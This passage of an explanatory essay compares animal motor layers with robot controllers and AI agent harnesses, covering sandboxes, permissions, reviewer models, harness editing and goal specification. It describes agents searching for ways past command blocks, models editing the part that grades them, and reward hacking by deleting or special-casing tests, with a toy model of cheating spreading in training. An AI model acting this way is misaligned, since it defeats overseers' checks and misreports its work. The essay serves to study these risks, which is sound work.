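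Merel and colleagues call this property partial autonomy and list it among six principles that recur in layered AI systems. Another is that each layer should receive only the information it needs. A layer that controls the legs needs the positions of the joints but not the purpose of the journey, so it can be trained to walk once and then reused for many tasks. A third is that the upper layer should work on a longer timescale, so that it sets when to turn and leaves each step to the layer below.

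Their own example is a simulated human body. The researchers first trained networks to imitate short recordings of people moving, then combined these networks into one lower-level controller that takes a compact code for the desired movement. An upper controller received the camera image and the task and learned which codes to send. It could explore by trying different human-like movements, whereas a network that starts by moving every joint at random almost never finds a useful action. But layers are not always necessary. Merel and colleagues also describe a single network without separate control layers that learned to run simulated obstacle courses and coped with people pushing the body. They expect layers to matter more when a system must perform many different tasks.

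Learned networks control both layers of the simulated body, and no one can guarantee what such networks will do. At a 2025 US National Science Foundation workshop, about seventy researchers discussed what AI could learn from neuroscience, including how to keep robots safe. The workshop's first report, by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, says that traditional controllers are safer than learned ones, which nobody can certify as safe, but less flexible. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a later paper from the same workshop, propose combining lower layers based on control theory, which have formal safety guarantees, with upper layers that learn.

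A robot arm working near a person shows what such a guarantee could look like. Suppose the arm can slow by 5 metres per second each second, and its brakes engage 0.05 seconds after a signal. It needs 0.05*v* + *v*²/10 metres to stop from speed *v*. If the person is half a metre away, the arm can stop in time at any speed up to 2 metres per second. A lower layer can enforce that limit whatever speed the learned layer outputs. If the brakes took 0.2 seconds to engage, the limit would fall to 1.4 metres per second.

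The guarantee fails if its assumptions are false, for example if the distance sensor is wrong, the person steps towards the arm, or the arm is holding a pan of hot oil that spills when it stops. Zador and colleagues say that how best to combine guaranteed and learned layers is an open problem, and expect it to take five to ten years. In the shorter term, they suggest giving robots force, pressure and temperature sensors that trigger automatic withdrawal, like a response to pain.

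Some of Zador and colleagues' claims about what robots can't do are less convincing. They write that AI cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes, but in 2025 the company Physical Intelligence had already shown robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms, and putting dishes in the sink, in homes that were not in their training data. Zador and colleagues themselves mention walking robots that cope with natural terrain and drones that race at the level of human champions. The case for guaranteed lower layers applies to capable robots too, because a robot that can do more chores without help has more opportunities to hurt someone.

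### A robot with three layers

*NeuroVLA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot controller with three layers named after parts of the nervous system. The controller is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such models usually send every adjustment through one large network, which in this case takes more than 200 milliseconds, so they can be slow to respond when the robot hits something.

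In NeuroVLA, the "cortical" layer is a large vision-language model that condenses the image and the instruction into a set of numbers representing the plan. The "cerebellar" layer is a small network that keeps track of recent joint positions and forces, and it adjusts each number *z* in the plan to

(1 + *γ*)*gz* + *β*.

The gate *g* controls how much of the original plan gets through, *γ* adjusts its scale and *β* shifts it. Suppose the plan has a value of 0.8, meaning "move forward quickly". In free movement, *g* is 1 and both *γ* and *β* are 0, so the value stays at 0.8. After a collision, the network could set *γ* to −1, which cancels the plan, and *β* to −0.5, which makes the arm pull back. Artificial neurons in the "spinal" layer then turn the adjusted values into movements. These neurons fire in pulses and retain some activity from one step to the next.

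Guo and colleagues tested what the layers contribute by removing or simplifying them. Adding the cerebellar layer reduced the average jerk of the commanded movements (how abruptly their acceleration changes) by 75.6%. On simulated manipulation tasks, particularly those with several phases, spinal neurons that retained activity over several steps did better than ones that worked in a single step.

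When a real robot ran into an unexpected obstacle, NeuroVLA recovered in 54.8% of attempts, while four other vision-language-action models never recovered and often kept pushing. Guo and colleagues report that with NeuroVLA, the arm began to withdraw in under 50 milliseconds, without waiting for the cortical layer.

This shows that the complete system recovered better, but not that it did so because it resembles the nervous system. NeuroVLA could use a fast stream of force measurements, while the models it was compared with relied mainly on vision. An ordinary rule that made the arm back away whenever the force passed a limit might have worked as well. Testing the other models with such a rule would show how much the learned layers add. Guo and colleagues recommend experiments that vary the feedback rate, delay and memory separately, and don't claim that their modules match the anatomy.

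NeuroVLA also differs from what Zador and colleagues propose, because all three of its layers are learned. Its lower layers are fast, and the spinal layer needs only 2.19 milliseconds of computing time on a special low-power chip. But these layers are not guaranteed to be safe, and the robot failed to recover in 45% of the collisions.

### Are permissions like reflexes?

Agents that work on a computer also have something like lower layers. Permissions determine which files, tools and accounts the agent can use. A sandbox isolates the agent's actions from other systems. A stop rule ends the run when, for example, the agent has spent a set amount of money. Like reflexes, these controls are simple, fast and independent of the agent's plan, but they differ from reflexes in at least three ways that matter for safety.

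Speed matters much less for AI agents. A falling person can't pause the fall to think, but an agent can usually wait a few seconds, or a day, before it sends an email. In Nakahira and colleagues' model, this would mean that nothing pushes the bike off course during the wait, so delay adds no error. A harness can therefore send a doubtful action to a slow and careful reviewer, which a spinal cord cannot do. Fast automatic limits are still necessary when conditions change while the agent waits, as when it trades shares or defends a network against an attack. In most office work, the better reason for simple limits is that engineers can check them thoroughly.

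Detecting harm is also much harder. A reflex responds to a physical signal, such as stretch or heat, that is usually a good sign of danger. Harm in language or code often depends on context. An email containing a customer's address may be a routine delivery note or a serious breach of privacy, depending on who receives it. A rule that blocks the command for deleting a database won't stop a script that overwrites its records one at a time. Simple limits work best for things a program can measure directly, such as the amount of a payment, the destination of a message or the number of records changed in an hour.

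A second AI model could judge the rest, but it would make mistakes too, and when harmful actions are rare, even a low error rate can make most of its alarms false. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the reviewing model catches 95% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. People who had to check every alarm might soon approve the flagged actions without looking. The reviewer could still serve as a first filter for a slower, more accurate check, but the final judgement would then come from the top of the system rather than from anything like a reflex.

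The third difference is that a capable upper layer may work against the lower one. An animal's cortex can suppress some reflexes, as when someone holds on to a hot dish to avoid dropping it, but both layers belong to one body and generally serve the same ends. An agent trying to finish a task may look for a way around a block on its commands. Suppose one command in 100,000 would get past the block. An agent that makes random slips is unlikely to hit on that command, but an agent that searches for a way through may find it quickly. Tests that measure only accidental slips would therefore make the block seem much stronger than it is.

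Designers also have reason not to copy the body's arrangement too closely, since permissions no longer limit an agent that can override them. In Brooks's robots the upper layers can override the lower ones, and Merel and colleagues note that complete override may sometimes be useful. It may well help a robot that must reach through a narrow gap.

A better model for a sandbox than a reflex is the protected memory in Doyle and Csete's account of computers. An ordinary program has no way to refer to another program's memory, so the operating system doesn't have to check whether each attempt is harmful. Similarly, an agent without a password for the payment system can't make a payment, by mistake or on purpose, unless it finds a password or a flaw in the software. It can then try unusual solutions inside the sandbox without anyone approving each step. The remaining weak point is whatever connects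 the sandbox to the outside, because a flaw there affects every agent that uses the same connection.

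## Supports that change as a system learns

An agent's sandbox should stay in place however capable the agent becomes. But engineers build other parts of a harness only because a model does something badly, and a better model may not need them. These parts are scaffolding, meaning supports that help a system perform or learn and can change or disappear as it improves. Animals rely on scaffolding too, and in a few cases neuroscientists have identified both the circuit that provides the support and the circuit that later takes over.

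### Stiff beginners

Beginners often stiffen some of their joints so that they have fewer to control. First-time skiers tend to do this with their knees and hips, which makes skiing clumsy and tiring. Bernstein thought that experts, by contrast, free their joints and use outside forces, such as the momentum of a swinging limb, to help produce the movement.

In 1992 Beatrix Vereijken and colleagues found the early part of this pattern in people learning to use a ski simulator, who held their legs and trunk fairly rigid at first and bent them more with practice. Learners of other skills do not always follow this sequence, so stiffening seems to be a common strategy rather than a law of learning. An engineer who gives an untested agent only a few tools, and adds more as its results improve, uses much the same strategy.

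### An eye reflex that moves its settings

The vestibulo-ocular reflex, which turns the eyes against a head movement, sometimes needs adjusting. If new glasses magnify the view by 10%, the eyes have to turn 11 degrees for every 10 degrees the head turns. Until the reflex adapts, the image slides across the retina with each head movement. *Translational Approach to Behavioral Learning* describes how nerve fibres carry a signal of this slip to the cerebellum, where the signal weakens connections that were active just before it arrived.

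The cerebellum seems to hold the new setting only temporarily. *Distribution and Structure of Synapses on Medial Vestibular Nuclear Neurons* cites experiments on mice, cats and monkeys that suggest adaptation held in the flocculus, part of the cerebellum, fades within 24 hours. Adaptation held in the vestibular nuclei, groups of neurons in the brainstem, appears to last longer.

Part of the evidence comes from disabling the flocculus, which can stop the reflex from adapting at all. According to *Cerebellar Motor Learning*, studies that found a large loss of earlier adaptation generally used shorter training than those that found a small loss, as one would expect if the brainstem gradually takes over. *Long-Lasting Visuo-Vestibular Mismatch in Freely-Behaving Mice Reduces the Vestibulo-Ocular Reflex* reports a physical trace of the change. After a long mismatch between what the mice saw and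 how their heads moved, the connections from the vestibular nerve to these brainstem neurons were weaker.

*Synaptic Plasticity in Medial Vestibular Nucleus Neurons* suggests delay as a possible reason why the elaborate circuit of the cerebellum needs a second store in a much simpler one. The slip signal takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the flocculus. If the head shakes five times a second, the signal arrives half a cycle late, when the eyes need the opposite correction. Training works only below about 10 cycles per second, yet the reflex is accurate up to 25. A change in the strength of the direct brainstem route would apply at every speed, so it could carry a correction learned from slow movements over to movements too fast to learn from.

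### Rats that no longer need the motor cortex

In the experiment described earlier, from *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing* (Kawai, Markman and colleagues, 2015), rats needed the motor cortex to learn a skill but not to perform it. To earn water, a rat had to press a lever twice, about 0.7 seconds apart. The team chose a task that needs precise timing but no dexterity, because researchers already agreed that the motor cortex matters for dexterous movement. With practice, each rat developed its own fixed routine of movements that filled the interval.

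Trained rats kept these routines after the researchers removed the motor cortex on both sides of the brain. In lecture slides, Ölveczky (2015), who led the work, compares learning in 15 intact rats and 11 with lesions over up to 30,000 attempts. Harvard's *creatures of habit* (2015) reports that he, like nearly all neuroscientists, had expected the motor cortex to produce learned skills.

Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, traced the handover to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives signals from both the motor cortex and the thalamus. Silencing the motor cortex neurons that connect to the striatum prevented rats from learning a skill but did not affect one they already had. When the thalamus neurons that connect to it were silenced, trained rats went back to pressing the lever as untrained rats do, and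 they could not relearn the task even though their motor cortex was still working. The motor cortex had therefore not kept a version of the skill that could take over when the input from the thalamus was lost.

Handover does not happen for every skill. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* describes an experiment that used light to switch off the cortex for moments while animals reached for a food pellet. They needed the cortex to start the reach and to carry out every step of it, however well they had learned it. Reaching for a pellet requires an accurate movement to a particular place, which the lever task does not. One of Kawai and colleagues' rats did make precise movements to the lever, and it got clearly worse after losing its motor cortex. (The method may also matter, since a brain has time to adjust after surgery but not after a flash of light.)

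*The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution* (Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues, 2024) compared rats that had repeatedly practised one three-part sequence with rats that had to follow changing cues. The role of the motor cortex depended on how much flexibility the task required. A support may therefore be safe to remove for a fixed routine but still necessary when the same movements have to follow new instructions.

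### Songbirds that learn by small errors

Young songbirds learn by trial and error, comparing their own song with one they have heard from an adult. They need to vary their song, because a bird that sang identically every time could not find a better version. Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005), in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, found one source of this variation in young zebra finches. They used a drug to silence LMAN, the nucleus that connects the basal ganglia circuit to the main motor pathway for song. The sounds and their order immediately became far less variable, and the variation returned when the drug wore off.

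The same circuit also steers the song. In *A basal ganglia-forebrain circuit in the songbird biases motor output*, Andalman and Fee (2009) played a burst of noise whenever the pitch of a chosen syllable was on the wrong side of a threshold. The birds shifted their pitch to avoid the noise. When the researchers silenced the circuit's output, the pitch moved back towards the range that triggered the noise, so the circuit had been adding a correction as the birds sang. But the motor pathway incorporated learned changes within a day.

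Suppose a bird raises its pitch by 20 hertz a day for three days. If the researchers silence the circuit on the third evening, the bird should lose roughly the last 20 hertz and keep the other 40, which its motor pathway already produces by itself.

*Dynamic top-down biasing implements rapid adaptive changes to individual movements* measured the timing more closely. The researchers stimulated LMAN just before a syllable with weak electrical pulses, set so that they barely affected ordinary song, and this eliminated the learned shift. The circuit apparently adds its correction each time the bird sings the syllable. This resembles the fast and slow processes in the model of force learning described earlier, except that here the fast circuit seems to train the slow one.

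### A robot controller with a cerebellum

Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, tested a similar arrangement directly, in simulated robots. They first trained a network to make a robot run, then froze its weights. A second module, modelled on the cerebellum, adds a correction to each command:

command = output of the frozen network + correction.

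Before any fault occurs, the researchers record how the robot's joints move at each point in a normal stride. Later, as the robot runs, the module compares the joints' movement with the recording for the same point in the stride and adjusts its own weights to reduce the difference. Its fast weights learn quickly and fade, while its slow weights learn 25 times more slowly and don't fade. A supervising program strengthens the correction when the robot's performance stays below its previous best and otherwise lets the correction fade. If a fault persists, the researchers fit a fixed adapter that reproduces the correction, so the module can correct the next fault.

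The table gives average scores over 30 runs on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, after three kinds of fault:

| Controller | Saw faults in training? | Weaker motors | Stiffer joints | More friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network alone | No | 3,612 | 5,093 | 11,958 |
| Network trained on random faults | Yes | 3,093 | 3,491 | 12,315 |
| Network that identifies the fault | Yes | 7,548 | 8,810 | 11,738 |
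| Frozen network with simple online correction | No | 4,000 | 5,517 | 11,672 |
| Frozen network with cerebellar module | No | 7,239 | 7,502 | 19,517 |

The cerebellar module clearly helped. With weaker motors and stiffer joints, it scored lower than the network that identifies faults, but that network had trained on the same kinds of fault and the module had not. On a simulated humanoid, the module scored 51% to 79% above the frozen network and beat every other method tested there. On a four-legged robot it gained only 20% to 24%, and with stiffer joints its score of 4,728 was almost the same as the 4,712 from simple online correction.

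The experiment gives much less support to the division between fast and slow learning. When Jayasinghe and colleagues removed the separate fast and slow weights, the three HalfCheetah scores changed from 7,239 to 7,100, from 7,502 to 7,132, and from 19,517 to 19,567. Single runs varied by thousands of points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Removing the supervising program had a larger effect, lowering the score with weaker motors to 5,843. Perhaps slow weights would be more useful over a longer period with several faults.

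Under some of the most severe faults, the module made the four-legged robot and the humanoid perform worse than the frozen network alone. It blocks any correction that opposes the network's command overall, so it may be unable to help when that command has become completely wrong. The researchers also fitted each fixed adapter to only one severity of fault. The main obstacle to copying this design for language models is that it relies on a recording of a normal stride, and nobody has an equivalent recording of what a coding agent should be doing at step 40 of a new task.

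### Control inside and outside the model

A language model gets its supports from the harness. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (April 2026) treats where control sits, inside or outside the model, as the most important choice in designing an agent. The harness can set permissions, save memories, count failed attempts and decide when to stop, or the model can learn to do these things itself. An agent might give up after three failures because the harness stops it, or because it learned in training that a fourth attempt rarely works.

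In a brain, the parts that predict, remember and act exchange signals constantly, so tiredness or doubt can influence a decision without being put into words. In an AI agent, the model and the harness exchange information only as text. If the harness allows three attempts and two have failed, the model can't take this into account until the harness writes it into the prompt. If the model's internal activity contains a sign of doubt, the harness can't respond to it unless the model's output states the doubt or engineers build a way to measure it.

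*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* calls this channel a bottleneck and also acknowledges that it is hard for engineers to work out in advance which facts the model and the harness will need from each other. This may be a bigger difficulty than the channel's width, since reporting that one attempt remains, for example, takes only a few tokens.

Dependence on the channel also makes agents sensitive to the wrapper, the essay's term for the harness. Changing the layout of a prompt or the format of a tool's description can change what an agent does on the same task. A poor wrapper can also hide ability. A model might look harmless in a safety test because its tools work badly, then become much more capable after a small repair. A readable channel can give false reassurance, because a model's written reasons aren't always the ones that produced its answer.

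The essay describes three ways to build AI systems, which differ in where they put control:

| Route | Who or what controls action | Main advantage | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | People, with the model as adviser, planner or checker | People keep the authority to act | Persuasive or badly calibrated advice, and people who stop checking it |
| Cartesian agents | Model and harness together | Engineers can build them quickly from existing models and tools, and can log or block actions | Sensitivity to the wrapper, the text bottleneck, and errors that build up over long tasks |
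| Integrated agents | Mostly the model, which learns from the results of its own actions | Potentially steadier behaviour when conditions change | Difficult training, expensive data, and fewer places to inspect or intervene |

The essay doesn't recommend one approach for every case. If agents with a separate harness become reliable on long tasks regardless of how the harness is built, there will be less reason to move control inside the model. If people learn to audit integrated agents well, moving control inside will have fewer drawbacks. These arguments are conceptual, and the essay doesn't test them with its own experiments. The least certain claim is that integrated agents would be steadier, since they are still hard to get working outside narrow settings.

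### An agent that rewrites a harness

Engineers can change a harness without retraining the model, and agents can now do part of this work. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with a harness whose only tool ran commands. GPT-5.4 attempted 89 programming and system tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark. A second agent, using the same model, read the records and wrote reports on why attempts had failed. A third agent edited the harness, which Lin and colleagues had divided into separate files for the prompt, tools, memory and other parts.

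The third agent had to state which tasks it expected each edit to fix and which the edit might break. The next round tested those predictions, and the system reversed edits that failed. The agent could not change the model or the grading program, so it could not raise the score by switching off the checks. Ten rounds took about 32 hours.

The success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex, a harness that OpenAI engineers wrote, scored 71.9% on the same tasks. Two other automatic methods, which left the tools unchanged and mainly adjusted advice or examples in the prompt, reached 68.9% and 72.3%.

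Lin and colleagues then tested parts of the new harness separately by adding each to the original harness. Long-term memory alone raised the score to 75.3%, the tools to 73.0%, and middleware (software that steps in between the model's actions) to 71.9%. The new prompt alone lowered it to 67.4%. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. Several parts made the agent recheck its work before finishing, so together they wasted steps on repeated checks. On the hardest tasks, memory alone scored 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the full harness.

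The 7.3-point gain is probably somewhat larger than the method would achieve elsewhere. It amounts to six or seven of the 89 tasks, and the researchers chose the best of ten rounds using the same tasks that had guided the edits. They also tested the finished harness, without further changes, on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It solved 75.6%, compared with 75.2% for the starting harness, a difference of two tasks, though it used 12% fewer tokens. On the original benchmark, it raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points, so the improvements were not specific to GPT-5.4, though some may have been specific to those 89 tasks.

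The editing agent was much better at predicting improvements than harm. It predicted about half of the tasks that began to pass after its edits, but only one in nine of those that began to fail. Its explanations would therefore give an engineer a fair idea of what an edit was for but very little warning of what it might break. Testing every edit on both old and new tasks matters more here than a convincing justification.

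### Supports that outlive their purpose

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a support that one of the company's newer Claude models no longer needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it was running out of room in its context, the text it can consider at once, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness clear the context and start afresh. When they used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, the model no longer finished early and the resets had become "dead weight".

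A support can also hold a better model back. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes harnesses that pass every tool result through the model's context. When engineers let Claude Opus 4.6 write code to filter the results first, its score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

Other supports only become useful once a model is good enough to use them. On the same test, the engineers let models summarise their earlier work when the context filled up. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much summarising they allowed. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. A team that had tried summaries on the oldest model and dropped them would have missed this. (Anthropic sells both the models and a service that runs agents, so it has an interest in customers relying on them. But anyone with access to the models can repeat such comparisons.)

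Better models do not necessarily need a smaller harness. Zhang and colleagues point out that the engineers behind Claude Code redesigned parts of it, instead of removing them, as the models improved. A harness for a more capable model may drop a reminder to keep working and add a way to coordinate ten agents at once.

### A new model overnight

In a bird, the support and the skill change together. As the motor pathway absorbs a correction, the other circuit has less left to correct, and both keep adjusting as long as the bird sings. A model and its harness don't automatically adjust to each other in this way. A company can replace the model overnight and keep a harness that suited the old one, even though the new model behaves differently. If the old model stopped too early, the harness may still prompt the new one to keep going, even if it already tends to work for too long.

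The problem can arise without a new model. Lin and colleagues developed their harness with GPT-5.4 set to high reasoning, where it gained 7.3 points. It gained only 2.3 when the same model was set to reason less or more. One reason is that the time and step limits suited the original setting, so longer reasoning pushed more attempts past the time limit.

An engineer can look for outdated supports much as the neuroscientists did, by switching off one part at a time and seeing what still works. For a harness with seven parts, this takes eight tests, one with everything on and seven with a different part off each time. But the method can mislead when two parts do the same job. Suppose that both the prompt and a separate program make the agent run its tests before finishing. Removing either one alone has no effect, so both look unnecessary, but removing both leaves the work unchecked. Trying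 every combination of seven parts would take 128 tests, and each would need many runs because agents' results vary so much. A sensible compromise is to remove parts one after another and test again after each removal.

Some researchers are trying to make the model and harness adapt together. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains one model both to solve tasks and to edit its harness. The model is small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters, but it performed about as well on a text-classification task as an earlier method in which a much stronger model designed the harness. This comes closer to what a brain does, but it also lets the model repair the part of the harness that evaluates its work. Lin and colleagues sensibly kept that part out of the agent's reach, since weakening a test may be easier than passing it.

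### Losing the places to look

Moving a rule from the harness into the model makes it harder to check and can make it harder to change. If a harness stops an agent after three failed payments, an auditor can read the rule, and an engineer can change it in a minute. If the model has learned when to stop, the auditor has to estimate the rule by running the agent many times, and changing it may require more training. People rely on harnesses to check an agent's behaviour, but they don't rely on a rat's motor cortex to check the rat's, so they lose no such check when its brain moves a skill out of the motor cortex.

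*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that control will move into models unless someone deliberately prevents it. Developers increasingly train models on the results of long tasks with tools, so models learn for themselves how to choose tools, recover from errors and decide when to stop. The harness may look the same while it controls less and less of the system's behavior. Companies also sell agents with the harness built in, which leaves customers with fewer places to add checks.

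Even simplifying an agent's tools can make its actions harder to check. If an agent issues refunds through a dedicated tool, the harness receives the customer and the amount as separate items and can hold any refund over $500 for approval. If the agent writes its own commands instead, the harness receives only a line of code. Anthropic describes a version of Claude Code in which a second copy of Claude reads such commands and judges whether they are safe. This keeps the flexibility of letting the agent write commands, but it replaces a rule that people can verify with another model's judgement.

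Engineers therefore need to separate supports that make up for a model's weaknesses from limits that protect other people. A better model may no longer need the supports, but greater ability is no reason to remove the limits and may be a reason to strengthen them. For example, Anthropic's engineers had kept passwords in the same sandbox as the code that Claude wrote and ran. They moved the passwords out of the sandbox, so the protection no longer depends on how capable the model is. Issuing passwords with fewer permissions would have relied on Claude not finding a harmful use for them, an assumption that gets weaker as models improve.

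## Where the goal comes from

Redundancy, feedback and prediction help a system reach a goal, but they don't set it. In research on movement this rarely causes trouble, because the researcher chooses the goal and anyone can see whether the person reached it. People who use AI agents have to specify the goal and find a way to measure success, and they can get either wrong.

### What theories of movement take as given

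In a typical reaching experiment, a dot appears on a screen and a volunteer moves a hand to it. Optimal feedback control describes how the hand gets there, but takes the goal of reaching the dot as given. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) reviews models in which the brain chooses the best commands under a "user-defined cost function", where the user is the theorist. The theory can therefore explain how two fingers share the work of pressing with 10 newtons, but not why the person is pressing.

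Theorists can also infer the cost function from the movements, but very different cost functions often fit. *Body Mechanics, Optimality, and Sensory Feedback* lists proposals that people minimise jerk, muscle effort, changes in torque, scatter or energy, and reports that each proposal described movement reasonably well in its own experiments. One reason, according to *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, is that models with different costs can produce similar arm movements.

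Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, tested whether a cost function inferred in one setting also holds in another. Eight people pushed or pulled a handle to steer a dot towards a target and scored more points the closer it landed. The researchers fitted a cost function to each person's movements. They then added a virtual cliff, below which a strong force dragged the dot down, and in some trials they also added random jolts. The fitted functions predicted roughly how people changed their steering, but not well enough to show that people were still minimising the same cost. A cost function can apparently summarise a set of movements even if people didn't produce them by minimising it.

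The same uncertainty applies to AI agents. If one coding agent aims to write correct programs and another aims only to pass the tests, the two may behave identically as long as the tests are thorough. A perfect record on a thousand such tasks won't distinguish them, but they will differ on the first task whose tests have a gap.

Reliability also makes a wrong goal more harmful. Suppose a company tells an agent to close the accounts of 1,000 customers who have asked to leave, but someone attaches the wrong list. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time closes 600 accounts by mistake, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time closes 999. The first agent's failures might also prompt someone to check the list.

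### Following a false error

A false error signal can lead a person's motor system away from the goal. Kim, Morehead and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant errors reveal limitations in motor correction*, hid volunteers' hands from view and showed them a cursor. The cursor moved outwards with the hand but kept the same angle to the target, wherever the hand went. The researchers explained this and told the volunteers to ignore the cursor and reach straight for the target. The volunteers' hands still gradually drifted to the opposite side of the target from the cursor.

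In a second experiment, the cursor missed by 1.75, 3.5 or 15 degrees, depending on the group, over more than a thousand reaches. All three groups ended up reaching about 25 degrees off course. The target was 8 centimetres away, so in the 1.75-degree group a false error of 2.4 millimetres moved the hand about 3.5 centimetres off target. People don't notice this drift, according to *Motor biases reflect a misalignment between visual and proprioceptive reference frames*.

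The automatic correction can even undo a strategy that works. *Contributions of implicit and explicit memories to sensorimotor adaptation of movement extent* describes an experiment by Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer, who rotated a cursor's path by 45 degrees and told volunteers to compensate by aiming at the neighbouring target. At first the cursor landed on the intended target, but the errors grew as the volunteers continued, because the automatic process kept correcting for the difference between where they aimed and where the cursor went.

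Other factors can influence this process. *The influence of task outcome on implicit motor learning* reports that people adapted at a different rate when the false cursor landed fully inside the target. In *Automatic, But Not Autonomous*, Liddy, O'Bryan and colleagues (2026) found that volunteers who counted coloured letters while reaching adapted somewhat more than those who only reached. But neither influence let people switch the adaptation off. Part of their learning followed the signal even though they knew what the task was and that the signal was false.

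### A part that learns and a part that steers

Some neuroscience addresses where goals come from. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two parts in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised in January 2026). The learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, so it contains most of the structures researchers study to explain motor learning. On his account, its outputs are useless at first and become useful through experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits. It runs some behaviours directly and sends reward-like signals to the learning subsystem.

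The division would explain how similar learning machinery can produce very different animals. A squirrel's steering subsystem might reward burying nuts, while a person's rewards social status. Each part also has its own senses. A circuit in a mouse's brainstem detects an expanding dark shape overhead, often a bird, and makes the mouse run. The genes could not attach this reaction to the visual cortex, because nobody can know in advance which cortical neurons will learn to represent birds.

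More abstract goals are harder to explain. People feel ashamed of a mistake in front of a colleague, but no gene can specify "colleague". Adam Marblestone, who studies the links between neuroscience and AI, explains Byrnes's proposed answer in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. Byrnes thinks the brain contains many "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, an innate circuit makes a baby laugh when it detects a hint of danger in an otherwise safe situation, such as tickling. An assessor learns which patterns of activity in the cortex come before laughter. Years later, a joke can activate similar patterns and make the person laugh.

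*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) connects the division to cell types. Recent atlases of the mouse brain identified thousands of distinct groups of neurons, with the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but largely repeat the same types. Chen and Macosko argue that a general learning system can grow by adding copies of a standard circuit, much as engineers enlarge a neural network, while each innate drive or reflex needs its own circuit.

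The cell counts fit this account, but they don't show that the varied regions teach the rest of the brain. Swallowing alone requires a brainstem circuit that coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing. A region that runs hundreds of such behaviours would need many cell types even if it sent no reward signals to the cortex. Stimulation studies are better evidence for innate drives. In rodents, activating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itching or nausea, and some people felt despair or shame when doctors stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus. The cell atlases also don't count as an independent discovery of the two-part division, because Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring it.

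### What AI designers could take from it

After a language model has learned from text, developers adjust its behaviour partly with a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Chen and Macosko suggest that such systems lack the many opposing drives that keep an animal's behaviour in check. Marblestone similarly argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but neglected the signals that determine what a network learns. He proposes comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts to find out what makes animals help each other.

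Byrnes is less confident that developers will use such findings. He expects them to copy the drives that make a system capable, such as curiosity, and to invent others that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. That drive would work well while the system was weak, but a more competent system would discover that it could also raise the balance by borrowing money or breaking into the bank's website. Byrnes would like to give AI something like the drives behind human kindness, but nobody yet knows how the brain produces them. It would not be enough for an AI to understand kindness, since some people can explain exactly what is fair and have no wish to act on it.

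One objection is that the division revives the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which evolution stacked a mammal's brain on top of a reptile's. Byrnes and Chen and Macosko all reject that theory, and point out that the earliest vertebrates already had a learning part and a steering part. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and brain theorist who also divides the brain in two, objects that AI modelled on the cortex would be safe because the cortex has no goals of its own. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to use a cortex by itself. An AI system needs goals from somewhere to do useful work, and its safety depends on what they are.

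The more serious objections concern the theory's evidence and usefulness. Marblestone acknowledges that its details are far from validated and that testing them could take large brain-mapping projects and many years. He adds that the theory may contribute little to AI safety if large language models prove sufficient for general intelligence. Even a complete account of how the human brain steers itself might not apply to a system much more intelligent than people. The Thought Assessors are also function approximators, so they will sometimes be wrong, which can make a reward that depends on them wrong too.

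### Passing the test without doing the work

Outside the laboratory, the body's error signals are usually hard to fake. Someone who slips on ice can't stay upright by changing what the inner ear senses. The volunteers in the cursor experiments followed a false signal, but the experimenters had created it, and the volunteers couldn't alter the screen by moving their arms.

An AI agent can sometimes alter its own error signal. If its goal is to make every test pass, it can repair the program, write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, or delete the tests that fail. The last two are reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Chen and Macosko recall that an AI system trained on a boat-racing game scored more by circling endlessly to collect bonuses than by finishing the race.

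Feedback normally removes errors, but it can make reward hacking more common. Suppose an agent cheats on 1% of its attempts, and a cheat always passes the tests, while an honest attempt passes half the time and only when the work is right. In a simple model of training, each round makes each approach more common in proportion to how often it passes, so the odds of cheating double every round:

| Rounds of training | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass | Attempts that do the work |
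|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 51% | 50% |
| 5 | 24% | 62% | 38% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 4% |

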